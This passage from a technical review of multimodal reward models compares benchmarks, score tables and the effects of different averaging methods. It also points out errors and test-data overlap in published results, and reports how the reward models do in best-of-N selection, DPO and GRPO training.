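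*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines the two for text-only data. People label pairs carefully, and language models use those labels as guidance to label far more. The team collected 40 million pairs this way and curated 26 million of them. A 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on this data did better on average than the best earlier 70-billion-parameter one. The result shows that human guidance can work at this scale, but the size of the dataset may explain the improvement as much as the guidance does.

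People could also test the cleaning methods directly, for example by relabeling a random sample of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues' method flipped, without seeing the original or flipped labels. VL-RewardBench's annotators needed 65 seconds per pair. At that rate, one person could relabel 500 pairs in about nine hours.

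## How well the resulting reward models work

Open reward models had overtaken some closed models used as judges in published scores by April 2026. Zhang and colleagues report in *DT2IT-MRM* that their 8-billion-parameter model picked the better answer in 80.5% of 6,128 pairs from three benchmarks, compared with 74.1% for GPT-5.2. The size of that lead depends on what the benchmarks contain and how the scores are averaged. The model does little better than guessing on pairs about code.

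### The three main benchmarks

For VL-RewardBench, Li and colleagues began with 3,785 answer pairs that four small VLMs had all misjudged, then checked them by hand. They threw out three quarters for problems such as two wrong answers, answers that differed only in style, or a poor image. That left 183 general pairs and 749 hallucination pairs.

The 318 reasoning pairs use questions from two tests, MMMU-Pro (college subjects) and MathVerse (mathematics). GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the questions, and the team paired only answers whose lengths differed by less than about 10%. GPT-4o drafted the labels, and people then checked them against the known answers. This may have favoured GPT-4o, which had the highest reasoning score of the 16 VLMs in the original test.

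Because the pairs in VL-RewardBench were selected to be hard, its scores are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary pairs. When Li and colleagues sampled pairs at random instead, Gemini models judged more than 95% of them correctly.

Yasunaga and colleagues built Multimodal RewardBench from 5,211 pairs in six areas. For general questions, three annotators judged whether each of two answers was correct and which was better, and the team dropped pairs without a clear majority. For knowledge and mathematics, one VLM wrote both answers, which limits style bias, and specialists paid $250 an hour checked the reasoning. Together, these new expert labels cover 46% of the pairs. The labels for coding, safety and short visual questions come from existing datasets.

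The public version has only 4,711 pairs because a restrictive licence kept the team from releasing 500 pairs about hateful memes. Those were among the hardest, and the best judge on them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 60.6%. Without them, the safety category tests only social bias, with questions such as whether a person in a photograph is rich or poor. The preferred answer is always "unclear", so a model that has learned to favour that answer can score close to 100%.

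MM-RLHF-RewardBench contains 170 pairs from 46 prompts, which the MM-RLHF team drew from its human-labelled data. One pair changes accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. A stricter score, Acc+, counts a prompt as correct only if the model orders all its pairs correctly. DT2IT-MRM scores 89.4% on pair accuracy and 71.7% on Acc+, while GPT-5.2 scores 68.2% and 41.3%.

### Two newer benchmarks

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, December 2025) contains 4,000 expert-labelled pairs, divided equally among four tasks. Three involve generating images, editing them or mixing them with text. Only the fourth, reasoning with images, is close to judging text answers. People scored over 90%, Gemini 3 Pro 75–80% and GPT-4o 59%. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 64%. The benchmark therefore leaves more room for improvement than older ones, but a high score may reflect skill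 at judging pictures rather than text answers.

*You Only Judge Once* introduced MR2Bench in April 2026. The reward model has to pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. This is closer to best-of-N selection than a pairwise test is. The image part has 240 prompts based on real users' questions, divided equally among visual questions, reasoning and safety. People ranked eight VLMs' answers to each prompt, and the team drew four of the eight at random.

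The video part has 495 questions, with answers from 19 VLMs. It is based on about 94,000 human comparisons, some of which contradict one another. For example, people might prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no ranking fits all three preferences. An algorithm removed comparisons until no such loops remained, which cut the combined set of preferences by 22%, from 57,998 to 45,036. The size of the cut suggests that many answers were close in quality.

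### Scores by model and tester

The table lists trained reward models first and closed judges last. VL-RewardBench has two columns because developers report either overall or macro accuracy. "Earlier papers" marks scores that Zhang and colleagues list but did not measure themselves.

| Model | Date | VL-RewardBench, overall | VL-RewardBench, macro | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF benchmark | Who ran the tests |
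|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IXC-2.5-Reward | Jan 2025 | 65.8% | 70.0% | 66.6% | 71.2% | Developers for VL-RewardBench; earlier papers for the rest |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | Feb 2025 | 50.2% | 51.0% | 67.1% | 82.0% | Earlier papers |
| UnifiedReward | Mar 2025 | 63.0% | 58.8% | 65.7% | 79.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Skywork-VL Reward | Apr 2025 | 73.1% | 69.0% | 74.4% | 65.9% | Developers for VL-RewardBench; Zhang and colleagues for the rest |
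| R1-Reward | May 2025 | 50.8% | 46.6% | 53.0% | 47.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| BaseReward | Sep 2025 | 82.2% | 80.9% | 72.8% | 91.8% | Developers |
| Omni-Reward | Oct 2025 | 72.0% | 64.8% | 70.5% | 61.2% | Earlier papers for Multimodal RewardBench; Zhang and colleagues for the rest |
| DT2IT-MRM | Apr 2026 | 83.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% | 89.4% | Developers |
| Molmo2-4B reward model | Apr 2026 | — | 82.2% | 73.2% | 92.4% | Developers |
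| Altered-caption model, 32B | Oct 2026 | 72.4% | — | 73.3% | — | Developers |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sep 2024 | 67.2% | 62.5% | 72.0% | — | The benchmarks' developers |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 66.3% | 66.5% | 71.9% | 82.4% | Earlier papers |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | — | 70.5% | 82.4% | 70.6% | *You Only Judge Once* |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | — | 75.0% | 64.6% | 71.8% | *You Only Judge Once* |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 70.2% | 67.0% | 75.3% | 68.2% | Zhang and colleagues |

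No model leads on every benchmark. Zhang and colleagues claim first place on Multimodal RewardBench for DT2IT-MRM, which scored 79.3%, but they did not test Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.4% in another team's evaluation. The order could change if one team tested both. On VL-RewardBench, DT2IT-MRM leads BaseReward by 1.3 points, or about 16 pairs, which is too small a difference to establish which is better.

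The Molmo2-4B reward model from *You Only Judge Once* had the highest average score over six benchmarks, 71.2% compared with 69.5% for GPT-5, which is a good result for a model with only 4 billion parameters. *You Only Judge Once* also claims the best results on these benchmarks, but its own results on two of them contradict this. On Multimodal RewardBench, the model scored lower than Skywork-VL Reward. On the image part of MR2Bench, it picked the best answer 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.0% for InternVL3-78B, an open VLM without reward training, and 87.1% for GPT-5.

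Two teams' scores for the same model can differ by more than the scores of different models, especially for judges that need a prompt. InternVL3-8B scores 37.7% on the MM-RLHF benchmark in Zhang and colleagues' list and 69.4% in *You Only Judge Once*. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench is 49.5% in the first and 66.7% in the second. Discriminative models need neither a prompt nor a program to extract a verdict, which may make their scores more stable. For example, both teams ran Skywork-VL Reward on Multimodal RewardBench and got 74.4% and 74.2%.

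### How the choice of average changes the ranking

Hallucination pairs make up 60% of VL-RewardBench, so they dominate its overall accuracy. Macro accuracy weights the three categories equally, so one general pair counts about four times as much as one hallucination pair.

| Model | General (183 pairs) | Hallucination (749 pairs) | Reasoning (318 pairs) | Overall | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
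| IXC-2.5-Reward | 84.7% | 62.5% | 62.9% | 65.8% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8% | 72.5% | 64.2% | 67.2% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.5% | 71.8% | 76.7% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| BaseReward | 68.6% | 92.2% | 81.8% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| DT2IT-MRM | 63.0% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 83.5% | 77.0% |

When Zang and colleagues published IXC-2.5-Reward in January 2025, it had the highest macro accuracy of any model, open or closed, but its overall accuracy was lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's. It judged about 62 more general pairs correctly than Gemini did, but about 79 fewer of the other pairs. BaseReward likewise has higher macro accuracy than DT2IT-MRM but lower overall accuracy.

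Li and colleagues recommend macro accuracy because the categories are so uneven. Neither average reflects the mix of questions users ask, so accuracy in the category closest to the intended use is a better guide for a developer. DT2IT-MRM beats GPT-5.2 by almost 20 points on hallucination pairs, which makes it the better choice for reducing hallucinations, but there is no reason to prefer either model for checking reasoning.

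The size of BaseReward's lead over GPT-5.2 also depends on how the three benchmarks are weighted. If each benchmark counts equally, BaseReward averages 82.2% and GPT-5.2 averages 71.2%. If every preference pair counts equally, the averages are 75.2% and 74.1%. The lead shrinks from 11 points to about one because Multimodal RewardBench, BaseReward's weakest benchmark of the three, supplies most of the pairs.

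The overall scores in Zhang and colleagues' list for Multimodal RewardBench mix two kinds of average. Those of BaseReward, DT2IT-MRM and GPT-5.2 match an average weighted by the number of pairs in each category, while those of IXC-2.5-Reward, MM-RLHF-Reward and Claude 3.7 Sonnet match a plain average of the seven category scores. Weighting by pairs would raise IXC-2.5-Reward from 66.6% to 68.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 71.9% to 73.6%. Claude would then rank above BaseReward, which scored 72.8%, although *BaseReward* claims that its model surpasses Claude on this benchmark.

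### Errors in published results

BaseReward's category scores on VL-RewardBench combine to well above its published overall accuracy of 82.2%:

`(183 × 68.6 + 749 × 92.2 + 318 × 81.8) / 1,250 = 86.1`

The macro accuracy of 80.9% does match the category scores, so the mistake is either in the overall figure or in a category score that also went into the macro average.

The final model's scores for general and reasoning pairs may have been swapped. In BaseReward's tests of seven versions of the scoring head, every version did better on general pairs (77% to 79%) than on reasoning pairs (65% to 68%), but the final model did better on reasoning pairs. Swapping its two scores gives 84.7%, which is closer to the published figure but still too high.

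The scoring-head results contain the same kind of mismatch. For a one-layer head, the category scores combine to 68.4%, but the paper reports an overall accuracy of 71.2%. This time the reported figure is too high, so the errors do not consistently inflate the models' scores. However, they make small differences between BaseReward's designs hard to trust.

R1-Reward's published results have a more serious fault. According to Zhang and colleagues, its developers always put the chosen answer first, so a judge that always picks the first answer would score 100% without looking at the image. In Zhang and colleagues' rerun, the score fell from 82.2% to 53.0% on Multimodal RewardBench and from 80.6% to 47.7% on the MM-RLHF benchmark, both larger drops than on VL-RewardBench.

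*You Only Judge Once* reuses the published scores for these benchmarks. With those scores, R1-Reward averages 66.5% over six benchmarks, the highest of the earlier reward models. With Zhang and colleagues' figures, its average would be 52.0%.

R1-Reward may still be better than the rerun suggests. *You Only Judge Once* tested it on the image part of MR2Bench by having it compare four answers two at a time and counting the wins. It picked the best answer 58.8% of the time, compared with 52.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B without reward training. When R1-Reward was given all four answers at once, its accuracy fell to 40.0%. InternVL3-78B also fell, from 65.0% to 52.1%, but Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 60.8% to 67.5%, and GPT-5 barely changed. Developers who use a generative model for best-of-N selection therefore need to test it in the format that the finished system will use.

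### Training data related to the test

A reward model can do well on a benchmark because it trained on similar pairs, even if no pair appears in both sets. The clearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues. They trained one model on 50,000 MM-RLHF pairs, and it scored 94.7% on the MM-RLHF benchmark but 51.2% on VL-RewardBench, about the same as guessing. Another model, trained on 50,000 of their own pairs, did almost equally well on both benchmarks.

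The training and test pairs from MM-RLHF share annotators, guidelines and a small group of VLMs that wrote the answers. A reward model can learn which VLM's answers the annotators usually preferred, or how they weighed detail against brevity, but this helps little on VL-RewardBench. BaseReward and DT2IT-MRM also trained on MM-RLHF data, so their scores of about 90% on the MM-RLHF benchmark are weak evidence that they are better judges than GPT-5.2.

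VL-RewardBench has a similar problem on a larger scale, because many reward models train on some of the five preference datasets behind its general and hallucination pairs. IXC-2.5-Reward trained on data from VLFeedback and WildVision, the two sources of the general pairs. It got 84.7% of those pairs right, 16 points above the next-best model in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. But a shared source does not guarantee a high score, since the model also trained on RLAIF-V, a source of the hallucination pairs, and got only 62.5% of those right.

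DT2IT-MRM's training data includes cleaned pairs from four of the five sources, but this probably explains only part of its lead over GPT-5.2 on VL-RewardBench. Before Zhang and colleagues added any of the older datasets, a version trained on their 337,000 single-image pairs already scored 77.7%, compared with GPT-5.2's 70.2%. The rest of the training data added 5.8 points.

The Molmo2-4B reward model's results are more suspicious. When its training set grew from 73,000 to 436,000 samples, its macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 62.1% to 82.2%, but its score on Multimodal RewardBench slipped from 73.8% to 73.2%. If the extra data had made the model a better judge in general, both scores should have risen. One explanation is that the larger set contains pairs resembling those in VL-RewardBench. However, the score on the image part of MR2Bench also rose by 10 points, so the extra data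 must have helped more broadly too.

The same paper's comparison of base models may be misleading for a related reason. Its reward model built on Qwen3-VL-4B averages 65.1%, six points below the Molmo2 version. But on five of the six benchmarks, the Qwen model's scores in the main results are identical to those of the version trained on 73,000 samples. The main comparison therefore seems to be between a Molmo2 model and a Qwen model trained on about a sixth as much data. When both were trained on 73,000 samples, they scored almost the same, at 64.8% and 65.1%.

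### Choosing among answers

Li and colleagues tested whether scores on VL-RewardBench predict how useful a reward model is. They had six VLMs act as judges, each choosing the best of eight answers to each question from MMMU-Pro. Judges' benchmark scores correlated strongly with the accuracy gains they produced, at 0.95 and 0.91 for the two VLMs that wrote the answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

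These correlations are impressive, but each is calculated from only six judges. Some of the benchmark's reasoning pairs come from MMMU-Pro, so the two tests are not independent. A strong judge can also help on questions with known answers by solving them itself, which does not show that it can judge an open-ended description.

Zhang and colleagues tried best-of-4 selection on more open-ended tasks with three reward models.

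| VLM that wrote the answers | Benchmark | No selection | IXC-2.5-Reward | Skywork-VL Reward | DT2IT-MRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 72.1 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 81.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | LLaVA-Wilder | 63.1 | 63.7 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | MM-Vet | 51.2 | 52.0 | 54.6 | 61.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 74.6 | 75.6 | 79.4 | 86.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | LLaVA-Wilder | 63.4 | 64.5 | 73.1 | 75.0 |
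| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | MM-Vet | 46.2 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 87.3 | 88.7 | 90.5 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-Wilder | 70.6 | 71.3 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MM-Vet | 57.8 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 58.7 |

DT2IT-MRM gave the highest score in all nine rows. It also had the highest overall accuracy of the three reward models on VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench, so in this case the model that did best on the benchmarks was also the most useful.

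MM-Vet, in the last row, is the exception to the gains. IXC-2.5-Reward lowered the score by 1.0 point and Skywork-VL Reward by 2.9, and even DT2IT-MRM raised it by only 0.9. MM-Vet includes reading text and arithmetic, so the reward models may have scored well-written answers above correct ones.

The sampling temperature may also have lowered the scores. Zhang and colleagues generated the four answers at a temperature of 0.9, which makes a VLM's answers more varied and often less accurate. If the score without selection came from a lower temperature, the reward models started at a disadvantage. Scoring a random choice among the same four answers would settle this.

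### Building pairs for DPO

The ranking changed when Zhang and colleagues used the same reward models to build DPO pairs for LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

| Pairs built with | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | LLaVA-Wilder | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 78.7 | 60.9 | 2.93 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 82.5 | 64.4 | 3.11 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 80.6 | 63.1 | 3.04 |
| DT2IT-MRM | 84.6 | 73.3 | 3.18 |

DT2IT-MRM was again the best. IXC-2.5-Reward beat Skywork-VL Reward on all three tests, although Skywork had done better in eight of the nine best-of-4 comparisons and its overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench is more than seven points higher.

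Best-of-4 selection depends only on which answer the reward model ranks first. DPO also uses a rejected answer, so it matters whether the reward model can recognise a bad answer and whether the VLM can learn from the difference between the two answers. Work from October 2026 on altered captions also found that two reward models can score the same on a benchmark but perform differently in use. However, the gaps between IXC-2.5-Reward and Skywork-VL Reward here are only one or two points on the first two tests and come from one training run each.

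### Reinforcement learning

*You Only Judge Once* reports a more demanding test, in which the reward model guides a VLM throughout training. The team used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method without PPO's critic. For each prompt, the VLM generated a group of four answers. Training made the answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. Only differences within the group matter, so shifts in the reward model's scale between prompts do no harm.

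The team trained Molmo2-4B on 50,000 open-ended prompts with two reward models. One scores each answer in a separate pass, and the other processes all four answers in a single pass, so it can compare them directly. The single pass is up to 3.9 times faster for four answers about a video, because the model processes the video only once. But each answer's score can depend on the answers before it, which reintroduces a risk of position bias. The team shuffled the order of the answers in training to reduce this risk.

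| Training | WildVision | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No GRPO | 54.6 | 92.4 | 3.98 |
| Reward model scoring answers separately | 55.8 | 91.6 | 4.17 |
| Reward model scoring answers together | 60.2 | 97.0 | 4.25 |

All three scores rose with joint scoring, while results on 24 standard image and video benchmarks stayed about the same. As with IXC-2.5-Reward and PPO, the gains were mainly in open-ended conversation. GPT-4 graded these three tests, so a bias toward longer answers could explain some of the improvement.

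The team attributes the GRPO result to comparing answers directly, but the reward model that scored answers separately may have been less accurate to begin with. The team trained both kinds of model on the same 73,000 samples. With Molmo2 as the base, the model that scored answers separately averaged 54.0% over six benchmarks, and the one that scored them together averaged 64.8%. With Qwen3-VL-4B as the base, the gap was only about two points, and separate scoring did better on the three older image benchmarks. Repeating the GRPO experiment with the two Qwen models would be a fairer test of the scoring method.

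*BaseReward* also reports gains in perception, reasoning and conversation from reinforcement learning. Each team trained a different VLM on different prompts, so their results do not show which reward model is better for such training.

### Coding, knowledge and safety

The category scores on Multimodal RewardBench show where reward models remain weak. The bias column is the public part of the safety category.

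| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 56.8% | 63.0% | 50.5% | 89.9% |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 67.0% | 70.6% | 62.0% | 91.3% |
| BaseReward | 70.6% | 82.7% | 50.3% | 81.5% |
| DT2IT-MRM | 75.7% | 87.0% | 52.6% | 93.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.1% | 76.3% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.5% | 78.2% | 62.5% | 99.8% |

Coding is the clearest weakness. Three of the four reward models do little better than chance, and Skywork-VL Reward only matches GPT-5.2. The task is to judge code that draws a chart or reproduces a formula, so the model has to predict what the code would display. A developer could instead run the code and compare the result with the image, which is how Yasunaga and colleagues identified many of the wrong answers.

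The coding scores may also reflect style. In about half of the coding pairs, the chosen answer is the original source code from a dataset, and the rejected one comes from a VLM. A reward model that gives higher scores to VLMs' tidy formatting would often choose wrongly on these pairs.

Knowledge scores have improved much more. DT2IT-MRM is 19 points ahead of IXC-2.5-Reward and within three points of the closed judges. Its size, as well as gaps in the training data, may explain why it still trails them, since an 8-billion-parameter VLM can store only a limited number of facts about medicine or accounting.

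The high bias scores overstate how well the reward models handle safety. On the 80 safety prompts in MR2Bench, where the answers are more varied, IXC-2.5-Reward picked the best of four answers 57.5% of the time and Skywork-VL Reward 63.8%, compared with 93.8% for GPT-5.

The BaseReward team trained a discriminative and a generative model on the same 200,000 pairs. The discriminative model scored 42.9% on bias and the generative model scored 75.3%. The team attributes the difference to knowledge that the generative model keeps from the underlying VLM, and expected more data to close the gap. This apparently happened for bias, where the final BaseReward scored 81.5% after training on a much larger mix, but its coding score hardly changed.

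### Video

Video is the least tested area and one of the weakest. The MM-RLHF benchmark has only 25 video pairs, and the other two main benchmarks have none. VideoRewardBench, from 2025, has 1,563 pairs. Several members of the DT2IT-MRM team had helped build it, but their paper gives no score for DT2IT-MRM on it.

In the tests for *You Only Judge Once*, IXC-2.5-Reward had a macro accuracy of 57.1% on VideoRewardBench, where guessing scores 50%. Skywork-VL Reward reached 62.9% without any listed video training data. The Molmo2-4B reward model scored 66.3%, close to GPT-5's 68.2%. It was least accurate on questions about details in short clips, at 56.9%, and most accurate on safety, at 80.1%. Reward models therefore seem worse at identifying what happens in a video than at recognising a harmful answer about it.

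On the video part of MR2Bench, the Molmo2-4B model picked the best of four answers 50.7% of the time. The highest score was 52.5%, from Gemini 3 Flash, and many far weaker models scored above 40%. This narrow range could mean that video is hard for all current models, or that the top answers are often too close for any judge to tell apart. The second explanation would fit the many contradictory votes used to make the rankings. Measuring how often a new group of people picks the same best answer would show how much models could still improve.
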